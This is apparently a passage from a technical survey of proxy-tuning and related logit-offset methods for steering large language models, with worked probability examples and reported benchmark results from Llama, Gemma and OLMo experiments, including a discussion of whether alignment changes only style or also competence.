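In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of the model, the "expert", on harmless online comments and another, the "anti-expert", on toxic ones. Then they added the difference between the expert's logits and the anti-expert's to GPT-2's own. The smallest pair reduced toxicity about as well as the largest, although it made the text less fluent. The average of the worst toxicity scores fell from 0.527 to 0.302 with small experts and to 0.314 with large ones. Proxy-tuning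 keeps this formula but uses an untuned model as the anti-expert, so that the difference measures the effect of tuning.

The bracket in the regrouped form comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The method subtracts an untuned small model's log-probabilities from those of an untuned large model in the same family, and favours the tokens with the largest difference. The subtraction was meant to remove repetition and drifting off topic, which are more common in small models than in large ones.

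### An example where the sum works

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose the answer so far is "He was born in" and only three continuations are possible. The probabilities below are invented.

| Continuation | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base (small) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
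| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.84 |
| a wrong city | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.12 |

Both base models favour the year, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The small tuned model has learnt to name a place, but it can't distinguish the right city from the wrong one. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the small pair's tuned-to-base ratios gives 0.04, 0.84 and 0.12, which already add up to 1.

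The ratio is the same for both cities, so Paris is still seven times as likely as the wrong city after the offset, as it was in the large model alone. The combined model answers the user's question, as the small tuned model does, and also gets the city right, which neither small model could do reliably.

### An example where the sum fails

Now suppose the next token is a digit in a calculation, and there are only two candidates.

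| Digit | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base (small) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.63 |

The large base model would have chosen the right digit. The small base model favored neither digit, and tuning made it strongly favor the wrong one, perhaps because its training rewarded committing to an answer it could not work out. The products are 0.28 for the right digit and 0.48 for the wrong one, which rescale to about 0.37 and 0.63, so the combined model favors the wrong digit.

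The damage came from the change that tuning made to the small model's prediction. If the small base model had also given the wrong digit a probability of 0.8, both ratios would have been 1 and the large model would have kept its 0.7. A small pair that is useless at arithmetic can therefore do no harm, as long as tuning leaves its arithmetic predictions unchanged.

The formula can transfer skill in the same way. If tuning had raised the small model's probability for the right digit from 0.5 to 0.8, the large model's probability for that digit would have risen from 0.7 to 0.90. The formula passes on whatever tuning changed, whether style or content, so a proxy-tuned model's good test results don't by themselves support the view that alignment is only a matter of style.

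### The strength coefficient

Some versions multiply the offset by a number $\alpha$ before adding it:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z^{L}_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{S}_{\mathrm{tuned}} - z^{S}_{\mathrm{base}})\right)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the untuned large model, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary formula. In the derivation, $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a higher value means a weaker penalty for drift. The *DExperts* experiments use 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for steering sentiment. Liu and colleagues leave it at 1 in their main proxy-tuning experiments.

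Halving the offset would correct the arithmetic example by raising the right digit's probability from 0.37 to 0.54. But it would also weaken the answer about Yo-Yo Ma, raising the year's probability from 0.04 back up to 0.20 and lowering the probability of Paris from 0.84 to 0.70. The same number scales the offset for every token at every position, so reducing it to shrink a mistake also shrinks the useful changes.

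Liu and colleagues found such a trade-off when they varied $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 2 on TruthfulQA. The answers became steadily more truthful as the offset grew, but they were most informative at $\alpha = 0.4$. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong offset makes the model decline to answer more often.

Researchers can also mix offsets. Mitchell and colleagues trained one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then blended the two implicit rewards in different proportions. This gave a smooth range of compromises between the two aims without new training. Adding the blend to a 70B base model gave better compromises than using it with the 7B one.

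### A new offset for every context

The offset is recomputed at each position, rather than being a fixed correction such as adding 2 to the logit of "However" wherever it might occur. After each new token, all three models take the text so far as input, including everything the combined model has generated, and compute a new score for every token in the vocabulary. With a 7B pair, two neural networks with seven billion parameters each produce the offset at each position. It can be close to zero at one token and very large at the next.

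Liu and colleagues give a clear example of a large offset. They fine-tuned a 7B model on maths problems whose written solutions put four hash symbols before the final answer, then added its offset to larger base models that had not been trained on those solutions. More than 99.7 percent of the combined models' answers used the hash symbols. Making a token with a probability of one in a million as likely as a near-certain alternative takes a relative offset of about 14 in logits.

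Large offsets may still be uncommon. Proxy-tuning with the offset from Llama-2-7b-chat changed the base model's top token at 13.5 percent of positions on maths problems, 17.3 percent on open-ended instructions and 24.6 percent on prompts that invite hateful text. The changes were most frequent at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues compared token ranks for Llama-2-7b and found that the top token changed at a similar share of positions, also most often near the start.

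As in the rank comparison, the models received different prompts, so the offset doesn't isolate the effect of training on the weights. Liu and colleagues gave both base models plain text but used the official template for the small chat model. On TruthfulQA, they also gave the chat model a system prompt with an instruction to avoid sharing false information.

### Normalising one token at a time

In the derivation, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) notes that computing the sum exactly is often infeasible for this reason. Mitchell and colleagues rescale at each token instead, which requires only a sum over the vocabulary. They describe this as an approximation, and it can change the result.

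Suppose an answer opens with either A or B and then ends either well or badly. The large base model, the small base model and the small model's tuned version each give both openings a probability of 0.5. The large base model ends well nine times in ten after A and one time in ten after B. After either opening, the small base model ends well half the time, and its tuned version does so nine times in ten.

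Rescaling over whole answers would make the combined model start with A 82 percent of the time, because A leads to far more answers whose probability the small pair's ratio raises. Rescaling at each token leaves the chance of starting with A at 50 percent, because the ratio at that position is the same for A and B. The combined model then ends badly in about 26 percent of its answers, compared with 10 percent when rescaling over whole answers.

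The token-by-token version isn't entirely short-sighted, though. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for a perfectly tuned model the ratio at a single token satisfies

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

*s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, and *s′* is the text with that token added. *V* is the reward still to come from a given point, minus the penalty for drift. The ratio therefore already reflects what is likely to follow a token, but the small pair's ratio reflects what the small model is likely to write. In the example, the small model did equally well after A and after B, so its ratio did not indicate that the large model should avoid B.

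### Rare tokens

A ratio of two tiny probabilities is unreliable because language models estimate the probabilities of very unlikely tokens poorly. In an example from the contrastive decoding paper, the correct continuation was "1961", but the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast. The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gave it a probability about 37,500 times lower. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

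The danger is smaller in emulated fine-tuning, which multiplies the small tuned model's probability for each token by the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's. A token with a near-zero probability under the tuned model will usually remain very unlikely. But if the tuned model gave a poor token a probability of one in 10,000, a ratio as extreme as that of "NetMessage" would make that token the most likely choice.

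As a precaution, Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for all but the small tuned model's most probable tokens. A mild version lowered factual errors per answer from 0.300 to 0.289, or about one fewer error in every 90 answers. Stricter versions raised the rate to about 0.35. The problem seems to have been minor for the Llama 2 models in that test.

*DExperts* removed tokens with low probability under the base model before adding the offset. Such a cut-off would prevent some nonsense, but it also stops the offset from promoting tokens that the large base model rarely produces. It could have blocked the hash symbols in the maths experiment, which the untuned model would hardly ever have generated.

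### What the method requires, and a cheaper variant

The three models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds and subtracts scores for the same token, but they can differ in family and internal structure. The method doesn't use the large model's weights, but it needs its scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 revealed only the five most probable tokens, so Liu and colleagues had to limit their use of proxy-tuning on that model to multiple-choice questions.

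Proxy-tuning takes three model runs per token instead of one. In timing tests by Liu and colleagues, a proxy-tuned 13B model took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned one, and a proxy-tuned 70B model took about 1.5 times as long. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. A pilot version that ran them in parallel took about as long as the directly tuned model but needed two more processors.

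Mitchell and colleagues instead had the small tuned model draft several tokens, checked the draft in one pass with both base models, and went back to the first token that did not match the full formula's result. This made a 70B combination nearly 2.5 times faster without changing its output.

In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) remove one of the three models. They train a network to produce the reward directly, instead of tuning a model and recovering its implicit reward by subtraction. During training, they add the network's output to the log-probabilities of a frozen pre-trained model and adjust only the network, using the same example answers and loss as ordinary fine-tuning. They can then add the network's output to that of any other pre-trained model with the same vocabulary, so generation takes two model runs per token.

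With a reward network trained on Llama-2-7b and added to Llama-2-13b, each token took 27.8 milliseconds, compared with 39.8 for emulated fine-tuning and 26.0 for the 13B model alone. Accuracy was similar to emulated fine-tuning. The reward network starts as a copy of the small pre-trained model, so it is the size of a full language model.

Portable reward tuning can still pass on a small model's weaknesses. When Chijiwa and colleagues trained a reward on the 1B model of the Falcon 3 family and added it to the 7B and 10B models, both did worse at writing code than with no tuning. The 1B model had hardly improved at coding during training, and Chijiwa and colleagues believe its reward therefore acted as noise.

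## How much of alignment the added offset reproduces, task by task

Liu and colleagues added the logit offset of a 7B pair to Llama-2-70B and report that this closed 88 percent of the gap between the base model and Meta's chat version. This figure, the best-known result for proxy-tuning, is an average over five scores. The results ranged from closing about half the gap on arithmetic to outperforming the chat version on questions that invite false answers.

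### The main experiment

Liu and colleagues used the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B to steer the 13B and 70B base models, then compared the results with the 13B and 70B chat models. They used greedy decoding for every model, with no worked examples in the prompts.

AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. On GSM8K, a model gets credit if the last number in its answer is correct. ToxiGen prompts the model with a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier measures how often the model's continuation is toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many built on common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues tested it in two formats, multiple choice and open answers, and the open answers had to be true and informative.

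| Model | AlpacaFarm, wins (%) | GSM8K, correct (%) | ToxiGen, toxic (%, lower is better) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | TruthfulQA, open answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
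| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

Adding the offset raised Llama-2-70B's win rate on AlpacaFarm from under 4 percent to 88 percent and reduced the share of hateful ToxiGen lists it extended from about two thirds to zero. The proxy-tuned models outscored the 7B chat model on every test except ToxiGen, where the chat model already produced no toxic continuations, so they gained something from the larger base models' pre-training.

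### What the average hides

Liu and colleagues summarise these results with a fraction:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{proxy-tuned} - \text{base}}{\text{directly tuned} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, the offset raised the 70B model's score by 22.4 points, while direct tuning raised it by 42.2, so the offset closed 53 percent of the gap. The table below gives this percentage for each test. Its last column gives the percentage for the 7B chat model instead of the proxy-tuned 70B model.

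| Test | 13B proxy-tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 7B chat alone, against the 70B gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 77% | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 105% | 121% | 107% |
| Plain mean | 92% | 87% | 76% |

The plain means are close to the published averages of 91.1 percent at 13B and 88.1 percent at 70B. At 70B, the proxy-tuned model was more truthful than the chat model on open TruthfulQA answers, and its 121 percent there offsets much of the shortfall in arithmetic. Capping that figure at 100 percent lowers the mean to 83 percent.

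The last column is a bigger problem for the average, because the 7B chat model closes 76 percent of the gap without using Llama-2-70B. Almost any working assistant will answer an instruction instead of continuing it and decline to add to a list of slurs. Most of the points on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen therefore come from a change in default behaviour, which a 7B model can make by itself.

A stricter measure is the share of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models that the proxy-tuned 70B model closes. The proxy-tuned model closes 70 percent of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 31 percent on GSM8K and 27 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The measure doesn't apply to the other two scores, because the 7B chat model equalled or beat the 70B one.

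The share of the gap closed also fell with model size on GSM8K and multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the two tests that mark an answer against one correct option or number, but rose slightly on AlpacaFarm. Direct tuning thus improved the 70B model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA in a way that the 7B offset didn't. It may have taught the 70B model a skill, or brought out one that the 7B model didn't have. The small pair's mistakes probably also lowered the proxy-tuned scores, since adding the offset passes them on.

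The base model's 9.6 percent on GSM8K is a poor measure of its arithmetic. One problem asks what a woman earns each day by selling the eggs she has left after breakfast and baking. Llama-2-13B answered only "$16". With the offset, it subtracted the eggs she had used, multiplied the remaining nine by the price, and got the correct answer, $18. Some of the gain on GSM8K must come from writing out the steps, which a base model may also do if its prompt includes examples of how to do so.

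### Which predictions the offset changed most

Liu and colleagues examined the worked solutions to find where the gain came from. At each position, they took the proxy-tuned 13B model's top-ranked token and subtracted its probability under the base model from its probability under the proxy-tuned model. They compared these differences between the left and right sides of every intermediate equation. Writing the left side of "16 − 3 = 13" requires deciding which quantities to combine, after which the right side has only one correct value.

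The average increase was 0.131 on the left of the equals sign and 0.056 on the right, a difference far too large to be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the offset helps more with formulating reasoning steps than with stating facts. That is plausible, but the measure favours the left side. After "16 − 3 =", a competent base model may already give "13" a probability of 0.95, so the offset can add at most 0.05. A small increase on the right therefore shows that the base model could already do the sum, and the larger increase on the left may partly reflect the many acceptable ways of starting an equation.

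They also listed the ten words whose probability rose most in answers to TruthfulQA. "Here" usually introduced a list, "Additionally" added a point, "While" introduced a concession about what other people might think, and "It" began a remark about what is important. "There" appeared most often in "There is no scientific", and "common" in phrases describing a claim as a myth. "Provide" and "personal" came mainly from sentences about what the model can't provide or doesn't have. The other two were "several", typically followed by "factors", and "respect", typically in advice to respect something.

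These words resemble the ones that Lin and colleagues found at shifted positions. But Liu and colleagues counted only words that occurred at least 100 times in the answers, so facts such as a name or date that answers a single question were unlikely to make the list. Some of the phrases also affect an answer's content, not just its tone. For example, "There is no scientific" commits the answer to rejecting the claim in the question.

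*Diff Mining* (2026) broadens this analysis. It compares the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base across many contexts and counts how often each token is among those whose logits change most, whether or not either model would have written it. It then groups the changed tokens using non-negative matrix factorisation, which can separate several effects of the same training.

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that instruction-tuning mainly affects "reasoning and style", not knowledge. This claim is weaker than the first view. If choosing the next step in a calculation is a competence, the offset changes competence as well as style.

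### Code, recent events and single tasks

The same method gives quite different results when the small model has learnt a subject instead of a way of answering. For code, Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on general code and then on Python. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves on about 88,000 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on about 7,500 worked solutions from GSM8K.

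In CodexEval, models write short Python functions, and in DS-1000 they solve data-science problems from Stack Overflow. The score on both is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. TriviaQA answers must exactly match an accepted answer.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B specialist | 68.9 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
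| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B directly tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B directly tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Gap closed at 70B | 32% | 28% | 98% | 76% |

The proxy-tuned 13B model was worse at both coding tests than the 7B code model that supplied its offset. At 70B, the combination beat the 7B code model only on CodexEval, by 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 problems. Adding the 70B model to the 7B code model therefore gained almost nothing on these tests.

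On CodexEval, the directly tuned models rise from 68.9 at 7B to 89.2 at 70B, so size helps a great deal when the large network itself trains on the code. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pre-training doesn't help a model that has already specialised, but this result counts against that as a full explanation. The large network presumably learns things from code that a small one can't, and the 7B pair's offset doesn't contain them.

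TriviaQA is the opposite case. The proxy-tuned 70B model scored within half a point of the directly tuned one and seven points above the 7B specialist. A 70B model learns far more trivia in pre-training than a 7B one, and tuning mostly has to teach it to reply with a short answer that the marking will accept. This fits the first view's account of what pre-training and tuning each contribute.

GSM8K appears in both experiments, which helps explain the weak arithmetic result. With the offset from the 7B chat model, Llama-2-70B solved 32.0 percent of the problems. With the offset from the 7B maths specialist, it solved 53.9 percent, slightly more than the 70B chat model's 51.8. The low score in the main experiment was therefore due to the 7B chat pair, not to a limit on what adding logits to Llama-2-70B can do. Training Llama-2-70B directly on the solutions used to train the specialist still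 did better, at 67.9 percent.

An offset can also add factual knowledge. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly stopped in September 2021, and Liu and colleagues tested it on 3,531 multiple-choice questions about later news. They trained Llama-2-7B on ten articles retrieved for each question, which raised its accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. They then used the difference between Llama's predictions before and after training to reweight GPT-3.5's answers, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. The gain is small but statistically clear, even though both Llama models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. A change in style cannot explain it, because GPT-3.5 only had to choose one of four letters.

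*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the sum to a related problem, in which a model that should forecast from a past date has been trained on data about later events. The sum can recover the target model exactly if and only if the difference between the two large models is linear in logit space, meaning that some pair of small models and some strength coefficient reproduce it. The paper's alternative is to ban the tokens on which the small models differ most.

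### Fitting the offset to the large model

Some offset would always reproduce direct tuning, because any change to a model's weights affects its output only through its logits. The shortfalls in proxy-tuning must therefore come from taking the offset from a smaller network. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) relies on the same fact. It uses the training examples and the model's own predictions to estimate the logit shift that a fine-tuning step would cause, then adds that shift without changing the weights.

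Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, blame the way the small model trains. In ordinary proxy-tuning, it learns to give the right answer by itself, with no information about the large model it will later steer. An earlier method, consistent proxy tuning, puts the whole sum into the training loss:

$$\mathrm{loss}\left(z^{S}_{\mathrm{tuned}} + \alpha\,(z^{L}_{\mathrm{base}} - z^{S}_{\mathrm{base}}),\; y\right)$$

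Here *y* is the correct answer, and training changes only the small tuned model. The small model learns little from examples the large base model already gets right, because the loss on them is low, and learns a correction for those it gets wrong.

A drawback of consistent proxy tuning is that training queries the large model for every example. Xie and colleagues query it on roughly 1 percent of the examples and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the remaining logits and estimates its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty is high, they query the large model instead. They report that average accuracy on several language benchmarks rose from 55.9 percent for the pre-trained models to 86.9 percent, well above methods that train the small model alone. Their method used 1.38 percent as many queries as consistent proxy tuning.

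These results show that better offsets exist. We learn less from them about alignment, because an offset trained this way contains whatever the large model was missing and no longer measures how tuning changed the small model.

### Varying the scale of pre-training and of tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used the sum to test which abilities improve when only one training stage is scaled up. They compared the small and large tuned models with two combinations: up-scaling, which is the same as proxy-tuning, and down-scaling, which adds a large pair's offset to a small base model.

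The experiments covered three model families: Llama 1 with its tuned version Vicuna, Llama 2, and Falcon, whose largest model has 180 billion parameters. Each model answered 256 everyday requests, such as for film recommendations, from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and scored its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would feel completely satisfied.

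The results are scaled so that the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. This is a harder test than the gap closed, because a combined model gets no credit for merely behaving like an assistant. Averaged over the families and prompts, up-scaling gave nearly 70 percent of the improvement in factuality and a smaller improvement in helpfulness, while down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness.

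The factuality result supports the first view fairly directly. An up-scaled model differs from the small tuned model only by the difference between two base models, so its extra accuracy must come from pre-training. The helpfulness result is harder to reconcile with that view. If tuning taught only a surface style, a 7B model should learn nearly all of it, and an offset from a 70B pair should add little. Down-scaling suggests that larger models learn something more from tuning, perhaps a better grasp of what a user wants. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as better adherence to the task.

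Two details weaken the comparison. The largest Vicuna model available had 33 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 1 base model had 65 billion. If the 33B model provided the top reference score for that family, up-scaling had an advantage there. Because of memory limits, Falcon-180B ran at reduced numerical precision for down-scaling, which probably lowered the quality of its answers.

The judge matters more. Mitchell and colleagues checked GPT-4's fact-checking against crowd workers on 100 answers from a Falcon model, chosen because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers. GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed on whether an answer contained any error in 61 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers then examined 30 disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points. GPT-4 was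 thus probably better than hurried human checkers, but it still made a fair number of mistakes, so the 70 percent figure is best read as "most of the gain", not a precise share.

### Results from other model families

Most of this evidence comes from Llama models released in 2023. *Nudging* includes an independent test of proxy-tuning on three model families, using 11 benchmarks that cover maths, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge.

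| Family | Large base | Small aligned | Proxy-tuned | Large aligned | Approximate gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 85% |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 61.2 | 74.4 | 79% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 39.2 | 72% |

The figures for the gap closed are approximate because the proxy-tuned scores come from 200 questions per benchmark and the others from the full sets. The Llama 2 figure is close to the one Liu and colleagues report, although most of the benchmarks differ. In all three model families, the proxy-tuned model beat both the large base model and the small aligned one.

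*Nudging* also suggests why a small pair's offset works on a large model. At shifted positions in answers to general requests, the large Llama-2 chat model's top token was among the 7B chat model's top three about 70 percent of the time. The share was about 60 percent for Gemma-2 and 47 percent for OLMo. The families rank in the same order by gap closed, but three families are too few to establish a relationship.

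A simpler method did better than the offset. The large base model writes the answer until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues. *Nudging* reports that this method averages 58.0 for Llama-2, 70.9 for Gemma-2 and 42.0 for OLMo, 5 to 10 points above proxy-tuning. Proxy-tuning adjusts every prediction, including those where the large model is confident and the small pair may be wrong. Leaving the confident predictions unchanged seems to avoid some of the resulting errors.

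### Transfer between models with different tokens

Proxy-tuning requires a shared vocabulary, so an offset from one developer's models normally can't steer another's. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this restriction by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, which all models can use as a shared vocabulary.

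The conversion finds every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including those whose last token runs past its end. For each possible next byte, it then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. Suppose the text ends in "hypot" and the model gives "hypothesis" a probability of 0.5, "hypothetical" 0.2 and "hypotenuse" 0.3. The next byte then has a 0.7 probability of being "h" and 0.3 of being "e". Once all three models predict bytes, the proxy-tuning formula applies as before. Generation is slower because the models produce one byte at a time, while an average token in their English text covers about four and a half characters.

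Hayase and colleagues took OLMo2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and added their offset to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, wins adjusted for length (%) | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, correct (%) | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
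| MMLU, correct (%) | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

The table has no version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with the OLMo recipe, so we can't tell how much of the gap the offset closes. Meta's chat model would be a poor substitute because it went through different post-training.

On AlpacaEval 2, which tests responses to open-ended instructions, the combined model only equalled the 1B assistant. Seven billion more parameters and Meta's much larger pre-training run did not measurably change how often the judge preferred its answers. This agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends mainly on the scale of tuning.

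On the other two tests, the combination scored more than 20 points higher than either model alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, usually with four options, so the base model's 27.8 percent is barely above guessing. That score almost certainly understates its knowledge, because its prompt contained no worked examples. The offset probably got it to reason through the question and choose an option. The gain on GSM8K is harder to attribute to default behaviour, because Hayase and colleagues gave every model five worked solutions on that test and the base model still scored 21 points below the proxy-tuned one.

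## The view that post-training adds competence and not only style

If alignment changed only style, a base model that had learnt only the aligned model's style should be able to do whatever the aligned model can do. Researchers who think post-training also adds competence have looked for tasks on which such a model does worse, and have found them mainly in maths and in questions that take several steps to answer.

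### Training only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to give a base model the style alone. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which turn it into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A final output layer then converts the hidden state into logits. Chen and colleagues froze every other layer of the base model and trained only a correction, $\Delta W$, to the output layer's weights $W$:

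$$z = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $z$ the logits. The frozen layers relate tokens to each other, for example by connecting a price to the right item. A correction applied after them can change which token the model outputs, but not how it has processed the text. Chen and colleagues call whatever the model can learn through this correction "superficial knowledge".

The correction learns by imitation. The aligned model and the modified base model receive the same text, and training adjusts $\Delta W$ to bring their next-token distributions together, using the KL divergence summed over all positions *t*:

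$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_t^{\mathrm{aligned}} \,\|\, P_t^{\mathrm{modified}}\right)$$

Training a model to imitate the aligned model, rather than on new example answers, avoids adding knowledge that the aligned model doesn't have. The roughly 3,100 training questions came from GSM8K, ToxiGen, TruthfulQA and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers tested the models on other questions from the same four sets.

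The new output layer was enough for safety. Llama-2-7B's toxicity score on ToxiGen fell from 0.77 to zero, and the share of its AdvBench answers rated most harmful fell from 66 percent to zero. The 13B model's results also fell to zero, from 0.85 and 80 percent. The new layer did less well on maths. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved, and the share of the gap between the base and aligned models that the new output layer closed.

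| Model | Base | New output layer | Aligned | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38% | 74% |

The TruthfulQA figures come from only 100 questions, so they are rough. The GSM8K test had 1,319 problems, and every model fell well short of its aligned version. The shortfall was proportionally larger for Mistral and Qwen, whose base models were already better at maths.

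Chen and colleagues also found that the imitation worked best at the start of an answer. The new output layer brought the KL divergence from the aligned model close to zero over about the first ten tokens, but more of the divergence remained later in the answer. Lin and colleagues had found the largest differences between base and aligned models at the start of answers, so the largest differences also seem to be the easiest to copy.

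### A correct layout with a wrong sum

In one GSM8K problem, Toula buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama 2's base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model laid out the same steps and gave the right total, $694.

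Writing out the steps, a change of style, was enough to make the base model use the quantities it had ignored, but it did not correct the addition. Even when the base model read the chat model's own working, its top token for the first digit of the total was 8, while the chat model wrote 6. That digit is content rather than style, and the whole answer depends on it.

In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The restyled model left out "three times a week" and answered 180 metres instead of 540. In a third, about an alarm clock, the base model wrote an endless series of sums, but changing only its style was enough for it to reach the right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the aligned models are better at reasoning and at combining information from the context. The three problems illustrate that conclusion but are too few to show how often each kind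 of error occurs.

The shortfall has two other possible explanations. Training only an output layer may be a poor way to imitate the chat model, and the study did not test this by training all the layers on the same 3,100 questions. The frozen layers may also be able to do the addition under other conditions. A prompt with worked examples affects the hidden state at every layer without changing any weights, whereas a new output layer can affect later hidden states only through the words it has already produced. The experiment therefore shows that the chat model's layers handle these problems better by default than the base model's do, but not that the base model lacked the skill.

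### Moving the correction to a larger model

The correction $\Delta W$ works only in the network it was fitted to, because different networks encode text in different hidden states. To get something transferable, Chen and colleagues trained a map, $M$, that takes the base model's logits and predicts how alignment would change them:

$$z_{\mathrm{aligned}} - z_{\mathrm{base}} \approx M \, \mathrm{top}_k(z_{\mathrm{base}})$$

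The function $\mathrm{top}_k$ keeps the *k* highest logits and sets the rest to zero. Low-ranked logits contain a lot of noise that differs between models. In a trial on ToxiGen, raising *k* above about 500 no longer helped on the 7B model and made the map less accurate on the 13B model.

The researchers trained the map on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, then applied it to Llama-2-13B. The 13B model stopped giving toxic or seriously harmful answers, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 23 to 55 percent. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.6 to 16.8 percent. The proxy-tuned 13B model that Liu and colleagues tested scored 26.4 percent on GSM8K, and the chat model scored 32.4 percent.

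In proxy-tuning, two small networks process the problem at every step. The map instead applies one fixed rule to the 13B base model's own predictions, so it can't do any of the arithmetic itself. The ten points it added on GSM8K, about two fifths of the gap to the chat model, must therefore come almost entirely from ability the base model already had. This is evidence for the view that alignment only changes style. The rest of the gap is still in dispute.

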